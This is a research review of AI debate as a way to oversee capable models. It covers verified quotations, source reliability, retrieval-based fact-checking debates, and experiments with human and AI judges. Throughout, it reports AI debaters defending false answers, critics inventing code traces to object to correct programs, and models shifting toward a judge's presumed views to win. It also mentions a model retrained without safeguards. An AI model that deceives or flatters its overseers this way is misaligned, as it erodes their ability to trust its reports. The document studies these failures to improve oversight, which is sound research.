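An ability gap can partly substitute for an information gap, as the gains on code and puzzles show, but only if the critic can find errors that the judge would miss and the judge can confirm them once the critic points them out. A more capable judge needs the critic less, as the larger Qwen judge did. But a judge that cannot see the story under debate still needs the debaters, however capable it becomes.

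The upper limit matters more for supervising very capable systems. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with three other oversight games and found that debate succeeded most often at a given gap in skill. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A wide gap lets the critic contribute more but also makes its claims harder to check.

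Evidence based on reasoning is also easier to fake than a verified quotation, because these judges had to trace the code themselves to check it. Critics objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, and 65% to 85% of the objections reviewed relied on an invented trace. False objections to correct puzzle solutions were much rarer, at 0.8% to 1.7%, probably because an invented rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples.

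Judges can invent evidence too. In one debate where both sides rightly approved a program, the judge rejected it over a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. Running the program on the disputed input would have shown that the bug did not occur. Testing counterexamples this way would make them almost as hard to fake as verified quotations, provided everyone knows what the program should output.

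Even an automatic test can be wrong about whether a program is correct. A mostly automated review by Elasky and colleagues flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of days, including the first and last. January 1 to 10 is ten days, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully predict that a correct program would fail this test, and the benchmark would count the critic as right.

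## Evidence from the open world that may itself be wrong

A short story is the final authority on what happens in it, so an accurate quotation can settle a question about it. Outside fiction, an accurately quoted source can still be wrong. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. The system relied on a source that gave the 2008 figure, 36%, although it had also found a more recent source that gave 52%, and a quotation checker would have verified quotations of either figure.

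### What a genuine quotation is worth

Suppose each source is right about yes-or-no questions 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. One source moves an undecided judge to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1, in favour of the answer it supports. Two independent sources that agree move the judge to 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. If the rival debater then finds two equally good sources for the other answer, the odds return to even.

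Verifying quotations adds less here than it does for a story. If debaters without the software invented one quotation in five, and half of the invented ones supported the wrong answer, verification would raise the share of quotations supporting the right answer from 90% to 100% for a story, but only from 66% to 70% for the 70% source.

Exact wording matters when the question is whether someone said something. A transcript can prove that a minister promised lower taxes, even though it is poor evidence that taxes fell. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a program that makes a second model call when a claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced". This call checks whether the cited passages establish who spoke, what they said and when.

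### Copies and large collections

The figure of 5.4 to 1 holds only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. News outlets often don't, because several may rely on the same press release. If the second source copied the first, the pair is worth 2.3 to 1, the same as one source. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the pair is worth 3.1 to 1.

Extra debaters can be redundant in the same way. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and all three read the same evidence. If the advocate and the domain expert both find that the evidence supports a claim, the skeptic cannot overrule them. But copies of one model may share blind spots, so the second vote may add little.

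Selection can do more damage than copying, because a debater searching a large collection will show the judge only the sources that help. In the table's model, each debater searches a pool of independent sources, each right 70% of the time, and needs two that support their answer.

| Sources in the pool | Chance of finding two for the true answer | Chance of finding two for the false answer | What finding two is worth |
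|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 9% | 5.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 97% | 47% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | Over 99% | 85% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | Over 99% | 99% | 1.01 to 1 |

With 20 sources, either side can almost always find two that support its answer, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing them. The whole pool would still be very informative, because it would typically contain 14 sources for the true answer and 6 for the false one, a split that favors the true answer by about 880 to 1.

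A judge can recover some of that information by asking for more sources. If each debater had to produce ten supporting sources from the pool of 20, the honest one could do so 98% of the time and the dishonest one 5%. The judge could also sample sources at random, as when assessing a story's tone, and follow the majority. Both methods assume the sources are independent, so they fail if someone can fill the pool with copies.

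### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues let debaters cite real web pages, including misleading ones. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false by comparing them with journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 results of a web search. They easily found reliable pages that supported the true version, but to find pages that supported the false version, they often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the results. GPT-4o then expanded the short extracts so the debaters would have enough to cite. The debaters, also GPT-4o, could choose from both kinds of source.

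The judges could question the debaters but had no access to the sources, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them. Citations came with web addresses, and some of the AI judges had instructions to count evidence as verified if it had a highlighted point and an address. This is a much weaker test than matching a quotation to a text, because an address doesn't show that the page contains the point. Some of the material also came from GPT-4o's expansions, although the researchers took care to keep these accurate.

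The human judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
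| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges, so its larger lead among mainstream judges is due to their poor accuracy with a consultant. Among skeptical judges alone, the lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers climate change and reports leads for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

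The honest side won 70.1% of the COVID-19 debates, a truth advantage of about 40 points. Judging by their first answers, what the judges already believed accounted for 26 of those points, and the debates added the other 14.

Consultants often persuaded judges even when they were wrong. The published counts imply that judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of consultants who defended the correct answer and 63% of those who defended the incorrect one. In the human study with hidden stories, judges agreed with 40% of consultants who defended the incorrect answer. The two studies differ in many ways, but a consultant who can cite a real page to support a false claim has an advantage that consultants in the story study lacked.

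Two features of the design favored debate. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and these judges had already practiced on consultancy. They also started out slightly more accurate, and comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy reduces debate's lead to about 8 points.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always reports 50% would score 0.25, and these judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

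AI judges did at least as well as people. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time. When GPT-4o played a person with the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters were given the same profile. The models' training data may have covered the claims, so their accuracy doesn't show how well they weighed the citations.

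The climate claims came from *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), a collection of 1,535 real-world claims, some of which have evidence on both sides. They are harder to judge than claims that researchers write for tests. A program trained on one such set labelled 77.7% of that set correctly but only 38.8% of the climate claims. Rahman and colleagues first tested 146 true and 37 false climate claims using only AI judges. A judge who called every claim true would have been right 80% of the time, so 80% is the baseline for accuracy on this set. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the GPT-4o judge's accuracy. Its accuracy was steadier with debate but depended on which side spoke first.

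### Debates with retrieved evidence

Fact-checking systems now often let AI debaters draw on search results. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, had two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news claim was true. During the debate, the system searched sources such as Wikipedia and labelled each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral towards the claim. AI judges scored the teams on five qualities, including factuality and the reliability of their sources. The teams' scores for each quality had to add up to seven, which ruled out ties.

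One of the tests used 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. A judge who called every claim false would have been right 56% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy without retrieved evidence | Accuracy with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering directly | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Two debaters, four turns | 68.5% | 70.7% |
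| Two teams, five stages | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Retrieval added 9.4 points for the single model but only 2.2 and 3.8 points for the debates, so most of the debates' accuracy didn't depend on the retrieved text. The best system was still wrong about 99 of the claims. When Han and colleagues showed people its explanations, the mistaken explanations could reinforce false beliefs, even when shown beside an accurate one by a human expert.

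Few of these systems check citations as strictly as the hidden-story experiments did. An exception is *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), in which a prosecutor and a defender argue over whether a video is a scam. Software matches each quotation to the named source and checks that any image cited was among the frames supplied. The judge then compares the arguments with the original video. This last step is essential because a scam video may promise guaranteed profits, and quoting that promise word for word proves only that the promoter made it.

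*Tool-MAD* (2026) lets its debaters search again in each round and gives them different search tools, which might make their sources less dependent on each other. The judge sees a "faithfulness" score that measures how closely each debater's answer reflects the documents they retrieved, so a debater who accurately summarizes a false page would score well.

The systems also handle conflicting sources differently. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives the supporting evidence to one agent and the refuting evidence to another, and the judge can extend the debate if neither is convincing. He et al. give both debaters all the evidence, so either can point out that a source is out of date. With a moderator they trained on synthetic debates, their method improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.0% when human fact-checkers chose the evidence and by 1.8%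 when a program retrieved it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) assigns an agent to each document and uses another model to combine the agents' conclusions. The tests vary how many documents support each answer and how many contain misinformation. The method did best when the documents conflicted heavily.

Another option is to let the judge decline to choose. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* must return "conflicting evidence" whenever the judge assesses some passages as supporting a claim and others as opposing it. This rule is sensible for a neutral search, but in a debate it would let a losing debater force a draw by finding one contrary passage.

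*Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a mediator and advocates that use different sources. In the 2024 preprint, one version of the system agreed with the website Skeptical Science on 96.9% of its claims. The debate still converged on the scientific consensus after the researchers added an advocate that relied on climate-denial material. This is encouraging, but if the mediator had learned the consensus in training, it might have reached the same conclusion whatever the advocates cited.

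### When evidence is missing or corrupted

Removing the evidence is one way to test whether a judge is using it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that models often keep their verdict after losing the evidence for it, partly because they remember relevant facts from training. The paper proposes training models to withdraw a verdict when the supporting evidence is removed. A judge that already knows the relevant facts may be accurate without the evidence, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the debate would help with a claim it has never encountered.

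Outside evidence matters more in some tasks, such as fact-checking videos, because a video can match a claim perfectly even when both are false. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a study of short-video fact-checking that did not use debate, found that removing outside evidence lowered the F1 score by 0.196, while removing evidence from the video itself made no significant difference to the verdicts.

Corrupted evidence can be worse than no evidence. *GPE* (2026) tests how quickly accuracy falls by mixing genuine documents with plausible false ones in controlled proportions. In the 70% example, if the false documents always support the wrong answer, a document picked at random is more likely to support the wrong answer than the right one once false documents make up more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the collection. Beyond that point, a judge who trusts the majority does worse than one who guesses.

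Models have not been good at discounting weak sources. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions. They showed models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 one paragraph from each side and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made models agree with a paragraph substantially more often, whereas adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect.

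Those models are old, and Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge a source only from its text. But *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that a language model's confidence did not reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

### Arguing about whether a source is reliable

A debater can challenge a source as well as the claim it supports. In one example from Wan and colleagues, the question is whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The article on the "no" side quotes officials from two trade associations, one for sweeteners and one for beverages, who criticize a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency. An opponent could point out the associations' conflict of interest, which makes the criticism weaker evidence but doesn't prove it wrong. If the associations would attack a flawed review 95% of the time and a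 sound one 90% of the time, their attack raises the odds that the review is flawed by a factor of only about 1.06.

An opponent could also ask where the evidence came from. The two sides' articles appear to describe the same French observational study. One emphasizes a 13% higher risk of cancer, and the other stresses that the study could not prove causation. The judge therefore has two interpretations of one study rather than two independent findings. A replication with new participants would add much more independent evidence than another analysis of the same data.

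Tracing a claim to its origin removes the mistakes that people make in repeating it. If each retelling of a yes-or-no fact has a 10% chance of reversing it, the account has a 90% chance of being right after one retelling but only a 76% chance after three.

These challenges lead to a regress, because the evidence that a source is biased usually comes from another source, whose reliability the other debater can also dispute. The regress can stop at something the judge can inspect. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on misleading evidence. It tries telling them to compare summaries with the underlying records and to trust the records if the two conflict. It also presents the same false figure as an anonymous forum post, a trade review or an official audit. An agent that judged only by these labels would be most easily misled by the audit, but checking the records could correct the figure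 in all three cases.

The regress can also stop at a source whose track record the judge already knows. A public register that is right 99% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 99. If the register has only one entry on the question, a debater can't search it for a more convenient answer.

A judge who doesn't know how reliable a source is should give it less weight. Suppose the judge thinks an outlet is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%. One report from it favors its claim by 2.3 to 1, but two that agree favor it by only 4.1 to 1, because both may come from an outlet that is no better than chance. One debater could raise the single report to 9 to 1 by proving the 90% figure, or the other could make it worthless by proving the 50% figure. To settle this, the judge needs a sample of the outlet's past reports that neither debater chose, and a way to find out which were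 right.

Experimenters also have to accept some source as correct without checking it further. Rahman and colleagues used journal articles, and Han and colleagues used the verdicts of Snopes editors. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with those sources, so a judge who correctly rejected a mistaken journal article would be scored as wrong.

The dispute about Nigeria could end quickly. Once a debater points out that the 36% figure is from 2008, the judge only has to compare two dates, provided both sides accept them. The aspartame dispute is harder to settle because a judge would need to know how often observational studies of this kind turn out to be right, and would probably have to get that figure from another source.

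## Debates in which the judge can check nothing

When checking one source only leads to another, a judge may have to decide on the arguments alone. The hidden-coin proof shows that truth has no advantage under ideal play if the judge also knows nothing about the subject and either debater could say anything. Khan and colleagues came close to this situation when they removed the quotations from their debates, and the resulting verdicts were their least accurate. But truth may keep part of its advantage with real judges and debaters, because the judges know something about the subject and the debaters don't play ideally.

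### A hundred claims without sources

The most direct evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who in October 2026 published debates on 100 claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and pictures of black holes. For each claim, they wrote a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. For example, they paired the true statement that Frontier is the first public exascale supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second, with the false statement that it is the first public petascale machine, which would be a thousand times slower. No outside experts checked the statements.

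Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each. Neither copy could concede, and each had to base its case on a broader assumption. In this example, one assumed that exascale computers exist and the other that they do not. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words.

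The published prompts give the debaters no source text, search tool or way to verify a quotation. The human judges were told not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, and those who read a debate could not question the debaters. They could only compare the arguments with each other and with what they already knew.

What the judge already knows could decide the debate. In one debate, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The honest debater cites Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. The dishonest debater argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can reject this without looking anything up, but a judge who has never heard of it has to choose between two confident accounts.

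### What happened to the human judges' answers

Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

These people are only some of the 507 human judges in the study's five experiments. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers can be added to the first 92. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

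| What judges read | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate, no discussion afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
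| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |

The 57.6% figure is weak evidence on its own, because 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Random guessing would reach the 58.6% across all three groups only about 0.1% of the time, so truth seems to have kept an advantage of about 17 points. Its advantage with human judges was 68 and 76 points in the hidden-story debates, where debaters could quote the text. Those debates also had different subjects and debaters, so the missing quotations may not explain the whole difference.

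In the COVID-19 debates of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, most of truth's advantage came from what people already believed. Here, by contrast, the judges started slightly on the wrong side, so the whole advantage came from the debates. Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain, because even with all 324 judges, the 10-point difference in final accuracy could plausibly be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.11).

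Judges had some sense of when their verdicts were right. Across the pooled debates, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

### Model judges that knew most of the answers

The AI judges started from a very different position, probably because their training data covered the facts. The table shows judges to whom the experimenters assigned no belief.

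| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but not significantly at the 5% level. It also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041).

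After the debates, truth had a 58-point advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, far more than with human judges. But the model's first answers had already favored the truth by 71 points, and only the human judges learned something from the debates.

The instructions may have contributed to the models' losses. The published prompt tells judges to rely on their earlier answer and the arguments, not on general knowledge. A model that followed this instruction would ignore its best basis for answering correctly. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small models' judgments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when it read the correct side first and 27.3% when it read that side second.

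### When a correct minority gives way

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels of three or seven. The prompts assigned some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels where every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted it (25.8% versus 17.7% with three judges, and 16.5% versus 8.6% with seven).

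Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when both sides argue on equal terms, which would count against debate's central claim. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that the judges with false beliefs may have held to them more firmly. The difference in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8% for three judges and 11.1% and 27.8% for seven.

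Judges seem to have changed their answers more because they were outnumbered than because they were wrong. In the uniform three-judge panels, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. These discussions also lacked debate's incentives, since no panel member gained by exposing another's mistake. Human groups showed no such drift, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

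### Confident falsehoods against neutral truths

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave the false side more freedom than the true one. They used questions from TruthfulQA, such as whether sharks can get cancer, which invite common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally. A judge from the same model family then chose between them. There was no rebuttal, and the judge had no evidence to consult.

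The measure divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all verdicts, so confident mistakes count for more. If a judge makes three mistakes at 0.9 confidence and gets seven questions right at 0.6, the score is 2.7/6.9, or 39%, although only 30% of the verdicts are wrong.

All five models tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most made this error least often when each side had a limit of 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little detail and much longer ones left more room for rhetoric.

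The results show that these judges could be misled, but not that lying is easier than telling the truth, because only the liar could try to persuade them. The judges were also not tested without arguments, so some of their mistakes may have come from misconceptions they already held.

People are vulnerable to one-sided arguments too. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two AI models arguing for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 points compared with people who faced no persuader. In the debates about technologies, an opponent answered every false argument, which may be why judges switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

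### Questions with no correct answer

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used questions with no correct answer and gave the judge no evidence. The questions were moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, so a debater could lie only by defending a view it did not hold. To find out what each of four models believed, the researchers asked it every question five times, then asked again with the question reworded. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

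All four models won more often when defending their own view. The 2025 study treats this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which views the debaters held, it rated the arguments they made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. If the models were simply bad at defending views they didn't hold, those arguments should have been rated lower.

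The judge's own opinions could explain both results. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater arguing for its own view will usually be on the side the judge already prefers. When debaters could choose a side and had information that the judge probably disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's presumed view, apparently to gain an advantage.

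### Why truth might win without evidence

Background knowledge probably explains part of the 17-point advantage. A judge who starts at chance may still recognize Concorde when a debater mentions it. The rule about broader assumptions also made the lies easier to catch, because the dishonest debater had to deny that a whole technology existed.

Research on single advisers supports this explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to change people's answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. On the questions where people felt least sure, the adviser in one experiment succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, not a significant difference. In first conversations, which were about questions where people felt sure of their answer, right or wrong,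 advisers across two experiments succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question can't detect false arguments.

Plausibility alone does not explain why people accepted true answers more often. In another experiment, when the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, people accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. With a conversation, they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. These comparisons were exploratory, and they don't fully match the results of the technology debates, where less confident judges gained about 4 points more than confident ones, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps the honest debater supplied some of the knowledge that the less confident judges lacked.

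Judges might also notice inconsistencies in the false account, but three short speeches give them few chances to catch a liar in a contradiction, and honest debaters make mistakes too. In the supersonic example, the honest debater gives 1976 as the year Concorde entered service, then says a 1973 ban constrained a functioning market. A judge who relied only on consistency might hold that against the honest debater.

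Another possibility is that models trained to be honest lie badly. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped six questions on which the model had most often conceded. However, removing a model's safeguards may not make it much more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard GPT-4o with a version retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. When arguing for a conspiracy theory, the standard model raised people's belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale and the retrained one by 13.6, but the difference was not significant. When arguing against one, they lowered belief by 12.9 and 12.1 points respectively. On average, truth had no clear advantage with either version.

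Telling the standard model to use only accurate claims reduced its effect to 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against one. Requiring accuracy therefore favored the truth, as verified quotations do in debate. But the model had no opponent in these conversations, and a model without safeguards has not necessarily practiced lying.

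An experiment with human advisers by Jones and colleagues also complicates the idea that insincerity is the problem, because disbelieving an answer did not by itself make people argue for it badly. When advisers argued for true answers they had rejected, they persuaded others 74% of the time, compared with 56% for true answers they had originally chosen. When they argued for false answers they had rejected, they succeeded only 26% of the time.

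The low starting accuracy explains only part of the headline result. If the 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed again, their expected accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. But most kept their first answer, and 35% of those who were wrong changed it, compared with 11% of those who were right. Across all three debate groups, the rates were 35% and 16%. At those rates, a group that started at 50% would reach about 59%.

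### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying what the judge knows and whether the dishonest debater knows it is lying. They could remove background knowledge by inventing a world and writing two versions of its description that differ only in the disputed fact. Each version would be true in half the debates, so the judge could not infer the truth from the wording of the answers. They could remove deliberate lying by giving the dishonest debater the false version without telling it that the version is false.

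| Subject | Dishonest debater | What could still favor the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Knows its answer is false | Judge's knowledge, weak lying, inconsistencies |
| Real | Believes its answer | Judge's knowledge, conflicts between the false account and known facts |
| Invented | Knows its answer is false | Weak lying, inconsistencies |
| Invented | Believes its answer | Nothing, so accuracy should be 50% |

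The real subjects would have to be events that people remember but that happened after the model was trained, since otherwise the model might know that its briefing was false. To test whether truth's advantage comes from debaters lying poorly or from inconsistencies in their lies, the experimenters could train debaters to argue for false answers and then vary how long the judge could question them. Practice should make the lies more fluent, while longer questioning should expose more contradictions. An 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 17 points would require about 260 independent verdicts per condition.

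Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Marcellino's debates about invented worlds come closest to the third row of the table. The honest side won most of them even when the judge could look nothing up. Knowledge of the real world can't easily explain that result. The honest side might have won because the other side lied poorly, or because the wording of the answers contained hints.
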